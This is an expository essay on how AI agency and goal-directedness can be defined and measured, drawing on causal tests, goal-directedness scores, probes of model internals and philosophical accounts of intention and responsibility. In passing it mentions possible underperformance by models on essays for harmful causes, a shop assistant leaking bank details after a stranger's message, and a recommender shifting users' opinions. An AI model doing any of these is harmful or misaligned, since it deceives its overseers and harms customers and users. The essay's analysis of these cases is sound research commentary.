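Some researchers want a test that examines the system's mechanism directly. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with it having beliefs, updating them, and acting on them to reach a goal. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) rejects the intentional stance as a foundation because it does not explain how an action begins. That criticism matters for a theory of what produces agency, but it matters less for someone who only wants to predict what a system will do.

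### Four conditions and the choices behind them

Abel and colleagues go further than the objection about goals and argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame, a set of commitments about what to count. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and divide it into four conditions adapted from *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde on minimal forms of life.

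The system must have a boundary with its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may count as part of the person holding it or part of the world, depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, an engineer can draw a learning program's boundary around the whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. This choice can change quantities such as the best available policy.

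To count as an agent, a system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. One formal test uses a causal model, but the choice of which variables to include can determine whether the model contains an agent.

The need for a goal raises the same problem as the thermostat and the rock. An observer has to decide which goals are meaningful, perhaps by preferring simple or useful ones, because the behaviour alone does not determine the choice.

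Finally, the system must adapt, which means that what happens to it must change what it does. A program that always gives the same response to the same input, such as a language model with fixed weights, meets this condition only if any change in output counts. Different inputs produce different responses, but the rule that produces them stays the same.

*Defining Agency* itself contains an objection to the idea that observers make these choices. Barandiaran and colleagues had only three conditions, because they treated goals and adaptation as one, and they required the system to set its own boundary and norms. If a system needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, something would have to mark off the observer, and so on without end. A bacterium sets its own boundary, because its chemical processes sustain one another and build the membrane around them. Some circumstances are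 therefore good or bad for it whatever anyone thinks. It meets all three conditions when it swims towards food. A person's Parkinsonian tremor does not meet all three, because it follows no norm of the person's own, and neither does a kitten being warmed by its mother, because the mother is the one acting.

The definition is not limited to living things, but it would exclude most current AI systems because they do not maintain themselves. A model's weights remain on a disk whether its answers are good or bad, and engineers keep the computers running. There is a separate dispute about whether goals that people give a machine can be its own. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the self-maintaining network to consist of chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and they accept that such networks can overlap in the same body. An observer therefore still has to choose which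 network to study, even though each network's own activity determines its boundary.

### Whether relative means arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices behind a reference frame arbitrary. Their argument, which they describe as purely philosophical, shows that judging whether a system has agency requires such choices, but not that every choice is equally good. They leave how to choose for further research.

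In one experiment by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then turned towards another. When the hypotheses allowed only agents with a single fixed goal, the agent family scored 92.1 and the device family 64.5. Lower scores meant a better fit, so the triangle counted as a device. When the hypotheses also allowed agents to switch goals, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle counted as an agent. The classification depended on which hypotheses were allowed, but anyone can check that the second set described the same moves far better.

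More evidence can also reduce the effect of the starting choices. If the observer of the cleaning robot had considered 1,000 goals instead of four, the odds would have favored the device description by about four to one. But each new kind of situation multiplies the number of possible tables by four, while the number of goals stays the same. If the robot still heads for its charger after ten kinds of situation, the odds favor the agent description by about 1,000 to 1, even with the longer list of goals.

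Choosing whether to describe a system as an agent or a device involves some choices that evidence cannot settle. If the device family includes all possible programs, it includes programs that plan towards goals, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed the length of a planner's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest treating slow programs as less likely. But then almost everything might look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty on agents to compensate. The right size of the penalty depends on how hard calculation is for the observer, so Nozick's Martians, who calculate without effort, would reasonably choose a different one.

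Comparing agency to speed helps up to a point. A passenger is still relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of taste. However, physicists have a rule for converting measurements from one frame to another, and nobody has supplied one for agency. Dennett doubted that there always could be one. In *Real Patterns*, he imagined two people who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently. Both predict her behavior well over the years, with some mistakes, but they disagree about what she will do at a crucial moment. He thought there might be no deeper fact about who was right.

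The better frame depends on its purpose. Dennett made this point about the chess computer in 1971, when he assigned the intentional stance to its opponent, the design stance to someone redesigning it and the physical stance to someone repairing it. For prediction, the better frame leads to fewer errors for the effort it takes, including in cases that weren't used to choose it. For prevention, the frame has to include something that somebody can change, such as the permissions of the furniture shop's assistant. Neither standard determines who should be held responsible for the harm.

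People also need to keep the frame fixed when they compare systems. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) measures agency relative to an explicit list of modelling choices and compares systems only when those choices match. Applying the same rule would expose a company that advertises its assistant as an ordinary tool under the customer's control, then conveniently describes it as an independent agent after it leaks a file.

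## Agency as adaptation and measured pursuit of goals

The same past behaviour can fit several descriptions that disagree about what a system will do next. One way to choose between them is to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether its behaviour changes. Psychologists have done this with rats for decades. In the experiments that *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews, a rat learns to press a lever for food. It may press to get the food or out of habit, and watching it press would not show which. The food then loses its value. A rat that presses to get the food should stop, while one that presses out of habit should carry on. Rats tended to cut back after moderate training but to keep pressing after extensive training.

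*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. The definition only requires the firm to respond to changes it knows about.

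### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse can get the cheese by going where it meant to go or by slipping into luck, so its chances are:

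Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the move will switch to going left. Changing the ice can have the same effect.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
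| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the last two rows, the mouse does best by setting off away from the cheese and letting the ice carry it back. These rows matter because a clockwork mouse that always turned towards the smell of cheese would get only the first two rows right.

An ordinary causal diagram would show only one round, in which the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects whether it eats. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these three, which governs how it is determined. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's rule, the one behind its position is the ice, and the one behind the meal is the odds of the cheese being on each side.

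```
rule --> choice --> position --> meal
 ^                     ^          ^
 |                     |          |
 |                    ice    cheese odds
 |                     |          |
 +---------------------+----------+
```

The line running back to the rule represents the mouse's adaptation, not an effect travelling backwards in time. The mouse plays many rounds, learns how the ice and the cheese behave, and adjusts its rule between rounds. Moving the cheese for every round changes a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt to that, but it can't adapt to a single move made after it has settled on its rule.

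Experimenters can draw this diagram without deciding beforehand that the mouse is an agent. They pick two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other changes. If it does, they draw an arrow, and they repeat this for every pair.

Two further checks show what the rule is for. The first is to cut a variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. Cutting off the meal changes nothing, because the meal affects nothing further in the diagram, so the mouse still adapts to the cheese odds. The second check is to cut the mouse's choice off from its effects, for example with a conveyor belt that carries the mouse left or right whatever it chooses. A mouse that acts to get the cheese then has no reason to change its rule when the cheese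 moves, but the clockwork mouse would keep turning towards the smell. An arrow that passes both checks connects a goal to the decision that serves it.

Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose the best available policy and break ties consistently, and the experimenters must be able to set every mechanism as they like. The procedure also goes wrong when two agents share a goal, as in one example where it identifies a person and a robot assistant that want the same thing as a single agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the meal, the mouse's position looks like its goal.

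Drawing the mechanisms can still expose mistakes. Everitt and others suggested in 2021 that a content recommender would have no incentive to change users' opinions if developers trained it on predicted clicks instead of real ones. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the predictions usually come from a model fitted to past users. If people reacted differently to what the system showed them, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. By their test, the system may therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

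### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as one designed to, but it isn't an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues worry that the method of Orseau and colleagues, which looks only at what a system actually does, could misclassify the rock as an agent. This seems a little unfair, since "it stays where it is" describes the rock briefly without any goal. Their stronger objection is that a single choice between left and right takes only one bit to record, so attributing a goal can't shorten the description, yet an experimenter can still check whether the choice would change under different conditions.

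Thermostats are harder to classify. If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired it differently. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that designed it as an agent, because this larger system does adapt.

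They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. If developers changed a game and trained a program on it again, the program would learn to play differently. But if the game changed after training, when the program's policy is frozen, the policy would generally keep making the moves that suited the old game. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but usually not the policy it produces. Barandiaran and colleagues also excluded most current AI systems, but because those systems do not maintain themselves. Under the causal test, self-maintenance is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency.

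Many systems count as agents if the definition includes the process that created them. Ryan Carey, commenting on the *Discovering Agents* post by zac_kenton (2022), asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He suggested that "proper agents" are those that can adapt by themselves, as people can without evolving again.

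This distinction helps us decide who acted. When a thermostat overheats a nursery, only the process that designed the thermostat could have adapted to the nursery. This supports Margaryan's view that talk about a machine's agency is really about its makers, though a proper agent would need a different account.

Carey mainly objected that nothing in a physical system marks which parts are policies and which are ordinary events. He doubted that there is an objectively right way to tell them apart, and concluded that the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt answered that repeated rounds provide a natural way to divide the variables, and that the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies concepts, whether or not anyone has a practical algorithm. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't give regulators a test they can run.

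### Telling a language model that things have changed

A language model with fixed weights resembles other frozen policies, except that people can tell it about a change in words. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant saves each order in folder A because the warehouse collects orders from there. Its prompt is then updated to include a note that the warehouse now uses folder B, and the assistant starts saving orders in B. Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and trained policies as borderline cases, but not prompts like this one, so what follows is an inference from their definition.

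The answer depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the complete mapping from prompts to outputs, the weights had already fixed it, and the news about the warehouse did not change it. If the policy is the rule an instance follows after reading its instructions, it did change, apparently because the consequences had changed.

The second reading seems better. Kenton and colleagues regard humans as perhaps the clearest case of agents and note that experimenters can tell them about a change in ordinary language. Nobody requires a person's brain to work by different laws afterwards to count the person as having adapted. On this reading, an instance with its prompt adapts, but the stored file of weights does not. This does mean giving up the idea that rules change only between rounds. A reader of *Discovering Agents* on GreaterWrong had already objected to that idea, because people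 can change their policy in response to a single event.

Switching folders once would still be weak evidence, since the assistant may have copied the last folder named in its prompt. The clerk could test this further with the conveyor-belt check, by telling the assistant that someone will move every order to the right folder anyway and then announcing another change of folder. If the assistant saves orders so that they get delivered, it has no reason to switch.

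Adaptation also comes in degrees. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. They place language models in the highest of Dennett's four classes, agents that learn from others, partly because people can teach the models some things in a prompt.

Experiments since then suggest that this depends heavily on what the prompt contains. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested AI agents on command-line tasks in which a change to the environment ruined a strategy that had worked before. Telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the performance they had lost, so they were evidently better at using this information than at discovering it themselves.

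Learning from a changing pattern of rewards is closer to what the mouse does. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes such a test of Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and halfway through, the experimenters swapped their chances of a reward, so that the option that had been worse now gave a reward 80% of the time. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it didn't switch at all. But it was trained to reproduce human choices, not to collect rewards, so its failure may be weak evidence about other models.

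In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed language models their earlier answers with a numerical score for each. Later answers improved, and they concluded that the models were optimising the score. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They gave six models programming problems with five earlier attempts at each, and the scores were either true, random or reversed so that the worst attempt ranked highest. Of 360 combinations of problem and model, 213 showed no improvement over answering without examples. In another 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or reversed scores. In only 14 did the improvement depend on the scores being true.

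In a separate test, seeing earlier attempts in the prompt, even without scores, made one model more likely to repeat them. The share of its answers that matched an earlier attempt rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. This is good evidence that improving over a conversation does not by itself show adaptation to consequences, but weaker evidence that the models had no goal. A model trying to write a working program can read the problem for itself, and it would be right to ignore a high score for broken code.

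Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when success would lead to an outcome they prefer. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and found that each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund one of those outcomes. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

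By the causal test, these models were not writing better essays to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly. But they did write worse essays when success would fund something generally harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against essays with no cause attached. The models may have been holding back, or the harmful text may have triggered habits from their training. Essay quality alone is not enough to tell which.

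### Scoring how fully a model pursues a goal

The causal test says nothing about how hard an agent tries. A model that builds poor towers from toy blocks may be incapable of building better ones or may not have bothered. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a score that separates the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

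goal-directedness = (actual return − baseline return) / (return at full use of capabilities − baseline return)

The return is the number of points earned on the task, and the baseline is the number random actions would earn. Suppose a model earns 50 points, random actions would earn 20, and the model would earn 80 if it fully used its abilities. Its score is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5. A less able model that earns 50 and could not have earned more scores 1.

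Measuring the 80 is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones and tested the models on each. In the simplest task, a model had to choose two blocks and build the tallest possible tower from them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

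The second task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height, which tests how many arrangements a model considers. In the third, the model also had to build the towers move by move, with a 20% chance that any move would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with three to five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but no model made full use of its abilities in the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4 Turbo and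 GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their scores.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

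These models are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking. The method assumes that a model that can do the parts of a task also understands how to combine them, and the researchers' reading of the transcripts mostly supported this. It also measures only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, for example, it may serve that goal by stopping after one measurement. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system is aimless, and a system with a high score may still have other aims, which someone worried about misalignment would want to know about.

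### Looking for the goal inside the model

Behaviour can also mislead observers about a system's goal when the system acts on false beliefs. A mouse that wants cheese will go left if it wrongly believes the cheese is there. *Robust agents learn causal world models* gives a theoretical reason to examine a system's internals, by proving that any agent able to adapt well to a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

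Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through square grids towards a marked goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model always received the whole grid as text. It made optimal moves less often on larger grids and in denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the top right corner.

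Keys did distract the model. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that training had taught it to associate keys with progress in games. By the causal test, this is a partial failure, because the model's behaviour did not fully adapt when the consequences of getting the key changed.

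To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers recorded the activity inside its network and trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to infer each square's contents from that activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and it placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers could then judge each move against both the decoded map and the real grid.

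| Grid size | Optimal moves on the real grid | Optimal moves on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Across the grid sizes, about 58% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been correct. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That is plausible, but with only four possible moves, some of these mistakes must have fit the decoded map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, so the probe used to decode the map missed some of the information the model used.

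Another probe tested for plans by predicting the model's upcoming moves from the network's activity. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activity from just before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activity from just after it finished, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the next five moves all correct in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model seems to have represented its route roughly before it reasoned and its next step more clearly afterwards. Over the same period, the accuracy of decoding its map fell from 75% to 60%.

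None of this shows that the decoded map caused the moves. The direct test is to move the goal inside the network, as Kenton and colleagues moved the cheese, and see whether the model heads for the new place. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of this by copying in activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. They could alter the model's choice of move only by changing every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it gave its answer. The goal's location clearly affected the moves, but the researchers had not found which part of the network carried that effect.

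### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no experiment of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. The basic difficulty they raise is how to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to stop another mouse from getting it. An observer can always add another detail to the description of the goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far will often fit the description with or without that detail.

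Experiments can rule out many of these descriptions. Swapping the cheese for bread distinguishes a desire for cheese from hunger, and the useless key in the grid showed that "get to the goal by the shortest route" did not quite describe GPT-OSS-20B. But every experiment leaves some finer distinctions untested, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no final list. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the goal in advance. They can measure how fully a model pursued the goal of building a tall tower without determining what its actual goal was, but their score therefore cannot reveal a goal nobody thought to test for.

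Some of the paper's other examples are easier to deal with. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so an earlier measure might count a wandering mouse as perfectly goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score from Everitt and colleagues could handle such cases, because it takes account of what the system is able to do. Since the mouse can do no better than random movement, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

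They also doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal in entirely different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues had more success with an easier task. They decoded the position of a goal that the prompt had already specified, using the activity of one model rather than the weights of many. Their results show that a probe can recover goal-related information from a particular model, but not that goals look alike from one model to the next, which a general detector would require.

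Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any notion of cheese, and a probe would then detect only "yellow". Painting a stone yellow would reveal the difference between seeking cheese and seeking something yellow, which is a reason to combine probes with changes to the environment.

Their objection about groups is the hardest to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The block-tower and grid experiments don't test this, because each had one model acting alone. An agent handling a shop's e-mail deals with customers, colleagues and sometimes other AI agents, so a high score on block towers may not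 reliably predict how it will act there.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument refutes the idea that a single number can measure a system's goal-directedness regardless of the goal, baseline and abilities considered. But a result that depends on these choices need not be arbitrary, as with the reference frames of Abel and colleagues. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings.

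They would prefer to study how AI systems' behaviour develops in realistic simulations that include other agents. The results would be useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles real use, which keeps changing. But people could learn from them without agreeing on what the system wants. The furniture shop could give its assistant a mailbox of messages from invented customers and strangers, count how many files it leaked, and restrict its permissions accordingly.

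## Agency as intention, reasons and social standing

A system can pursue a goal and adapt when circumstances change without doing anything on purpose. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the usual philosophical account of action treats intentional action as basic, so an agent must be able to act intentionally, which usually means acting for a reason. This account comes from work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s.

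Davidson added that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and knows that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either reason would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's view, only Larry's desire for a haircut and his belief that he can get one there explain it, because only they caused it.

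For a movement to be intentional, the desire and belief behind it must also cause it in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. One proposed fix is to require that the movement respond to information. A climber letting go on purpose would act differently if he learned that a latch still held the rope to his hips, but a hand slipping from nerves would slip anyway. This requirement is close to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, which checks whether behaviour would change if its consequences did.

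People also do things they don't intend. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may alert a burglar, and alerting the burglar is still something she did, because she meant to flip the switch. Similarly, leaking the file was the furniture shop assistant's own action, though an unintentional one, if the assistant intended to answer the stranger's message, but it was not the assistant's action in this sense if the assistant had no intentions at all. The leak may also have been an unintentional action of the clerk's, since it followed from the instruction to clear the inbox.

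The standard account requires more than goal pursuit. Orseau and colleagues counted the cleaning robot that always headed for its charger as an agent because a goal gave a short description of its moves. The standard account would also require the robot to have internal states that represent the charger and a way of reaching it, and that cause its moves. Bacteria don't meet this requirement, and Davidson thought no animal without language does either. Many philosophers therefore treat the account as describing one important kind of agency and accept that simpler kinds exist.

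### The argument that language models make no commitments

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet (2026), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that language models don't meet this standard and that this matters morally. His premise is that only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed to a course of action and can defend or disown it, whereas someone who injures a friend during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment, and people don't usually blame him.

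The next premise is that making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. "Intentionality" here means being about something. When a woman thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog and has that meaning for her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls this kind of intentionality derived. A promise needs the intrinsic kind, because the person making it has to understand what she has promised and recognise later whether she did it.

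Keshet then argues that this kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires. It means acting for reasons and owning the result, so adding randomness doesn't produce it. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software often picks one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but Keshet denies that this variation is a choice.

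Keshet's last premise is that language models lack intrinsic intentionality and ownership of what they do. He relies on John Searle's argument that following formal rules for symbols is not understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire meaning of their own. He thinks adding images and sound helps only a little, because text still dominates what such models produce. Models that reason in steps still generate text and select among the results by likelihood, consistency or a score that someone else defined. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, and Keshet thinks it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

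He concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. He doesn't object to using the intentional stance to predict a model's behavior, because he thinks accurate predictions don't show that the model's states mean anything to it.

Keshet is right about randomness, but software can remove it by always picking the most probable token, and we still wouldn't know what kind of process produced the probabilities. He also writes that models learn to predict human text and never sample their own answers during training, but developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. That doesn't give the model's words intrinsic meaning, but it makes "statistical regularities in language use" too narrow a description of what training rewards.

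### Whether the right organisation is enough

Functionalists define mental states by what they do. A belief, for example, is a state that evidence produces and that combines with desires to cause behaviour, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer. The standard theory of action fits this view well. On that theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being can act intentionally if it has "the right functional organization".

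Keshet replies that producing the right outputs from the right inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This reply works against someone who looks only at outputs, but functionalists also care about the causes inside the system. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is sufficient without intrinsic meaning. Functionalists deny this, so he needs a further argument for it.

Functionalists need to show that language models have the right organisation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention formally and applies the definition to language models. But the definition assumes that a system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and the paper concedes that it is unclear whether language models do this. The map that Arghal and colleagues partly decoded from a model's internal activity is more direct evidence. If such a map guides the model,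 the map has a function that doesn't depend on anyone reading it, unlike the number on a thermometer. Keshet could still deny that the map means anything to the model, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle that.

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) argues that machines may choose their actions but are excused from responsibility for them because their designers predetermined the beliefs and desires behind those choices.

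A reply can draw on *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a University of Michigan working paper by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, updated in July 2026. Chai and Railton agree that people set most of the goals of current AI agents, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination. But they point out that people acquire most of their own knowledge, skills and goals from others. A woman who learned ambition from her parents is still to blame if she cheats to get ahead.

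So a goal's outside origin is not enough to excuse anyone. The ability to revise a goal seems more important. Chai and Railton note that people change their ultimate goals, while current AI systems mostly form sub-goals and plans. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that persons are distinct in caring which of their desires move them. This reply weakens Courtenage's argument but not Keshet's, which would apply even to a goal that a machine had invented entirely by itself.

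### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set aside the question of minds and require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An agent is interactive if a stimulus changes its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer considers. Suppose a timer starts the shop's assistant every thirty minutes. An observer who watches only the mailbox sees the assistant start work without a stimulus, while one who treats the timer as a separate device sees the assistant respond to it. As with the reference frames of Abel and colleagues, the result means little until the observer states which level they chose.

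Floridi and Sanders also define moral agency without mentioning minds. An observer sets a threshold on some observable feature, and an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for the e-mail assistant is that it sends no bank details to strangers, one leak makes it evil. Calling the software evil in this sense doesn't blame it, because Floridi and Sanders separate being a source of good or harm from being responsible for it. Their approach can identify systems that need watching, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be, so people still have to do the moral reasoning.

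Floridi later described AI as "agency without intelligence", meaning that a system can act effectively without being intelligent. Others used his and Sanders's method to reach less generous conclusions about machines. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) used the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It also considered whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible.

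The best-known objection to treating computers as moral agents comes from Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006), which argues that computer behaviour meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency but lacks an "intending to act" that arises from the agent's freedom. Johnson still distinguished computers from objects like rocks, which express nobody's purpose when they roll onto a road. A lock, by contrast, keeps people out because somebody wanted it to, and that intention remains part of the lock even when its maker is absent. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, she and Thomas Powers described computers as surrogate agents.

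Her objection is very convincing for a lock. A trained model is a harder case, because its developers did not write the rule that produced a particular reply, and nobody at the shop or the developer intended to send bank details to a stranger. Johnson could answer that people intended the assistant to satisfy customers and save wages, and that these intentions explain much of what went wrong. That is a good reason to examine the developer's and the shop's decisions when trying to prevent another leak, but knowing their intentions does little to help predict the assistant's next reply.

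The appeal to freedom is easier to challenge. If a computer isn't free because its design and inputs determine its behaviour, people may not be free either, since their brains also obey physical laws. Keshet avoids this problem by defining free will in terms of reasons and ownership.

### Agency as a standing that people confer

Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, argues in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that the kind of agency that matters for responsibility is a standing within a human practice. Fenoglio thinks both sides ask the wrong question when they look for a capacity inside the machine.

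He takes the details from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to keeping score. A person who asserts something takes on a commitment. Her listeners keep track of what she is committed to, ask for her reasons, decide whether she was entitled to say it, and hold her to it later. When people talk with a language model, only the people keep score. They decide whether an output is correct and answer for what follows from it. The output has no standing in the conversation unless somebody takes it up.

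A spectator at a tennis match who shouts "out" hasn't made a call, however good her eyesight, because nobody has made her a line judge. Fenoglio similarly argues that no improvement in a model's abilities, including the ability to report accurately on its own internal states, can give it standing. For a model to have standing, others would have to be able to challenge and sanction it, and it would have to bear the consequences. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that standing.

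Fenoglio describes AI agents as delegated human agency. People set the objective, the limits and the stopping conditions, and the software chooses steps within them. He calls it unsupervised execution when the software finds a path nobody anticipated, and says the people who delegated the task remain accountable.

This explains why a company can't escape responsibility just by selling a more capable product, but it is much less useful for predicting harm. On Fenoglio's view, messages between AI systems have no communicative standing if no person ever reads them or acts on them, although he accepts that they can have effects. For example, if the shop's assistant persuades a supplier's AI agent to ship forty sofas, the sofas will arrive even if the messages had no standing.

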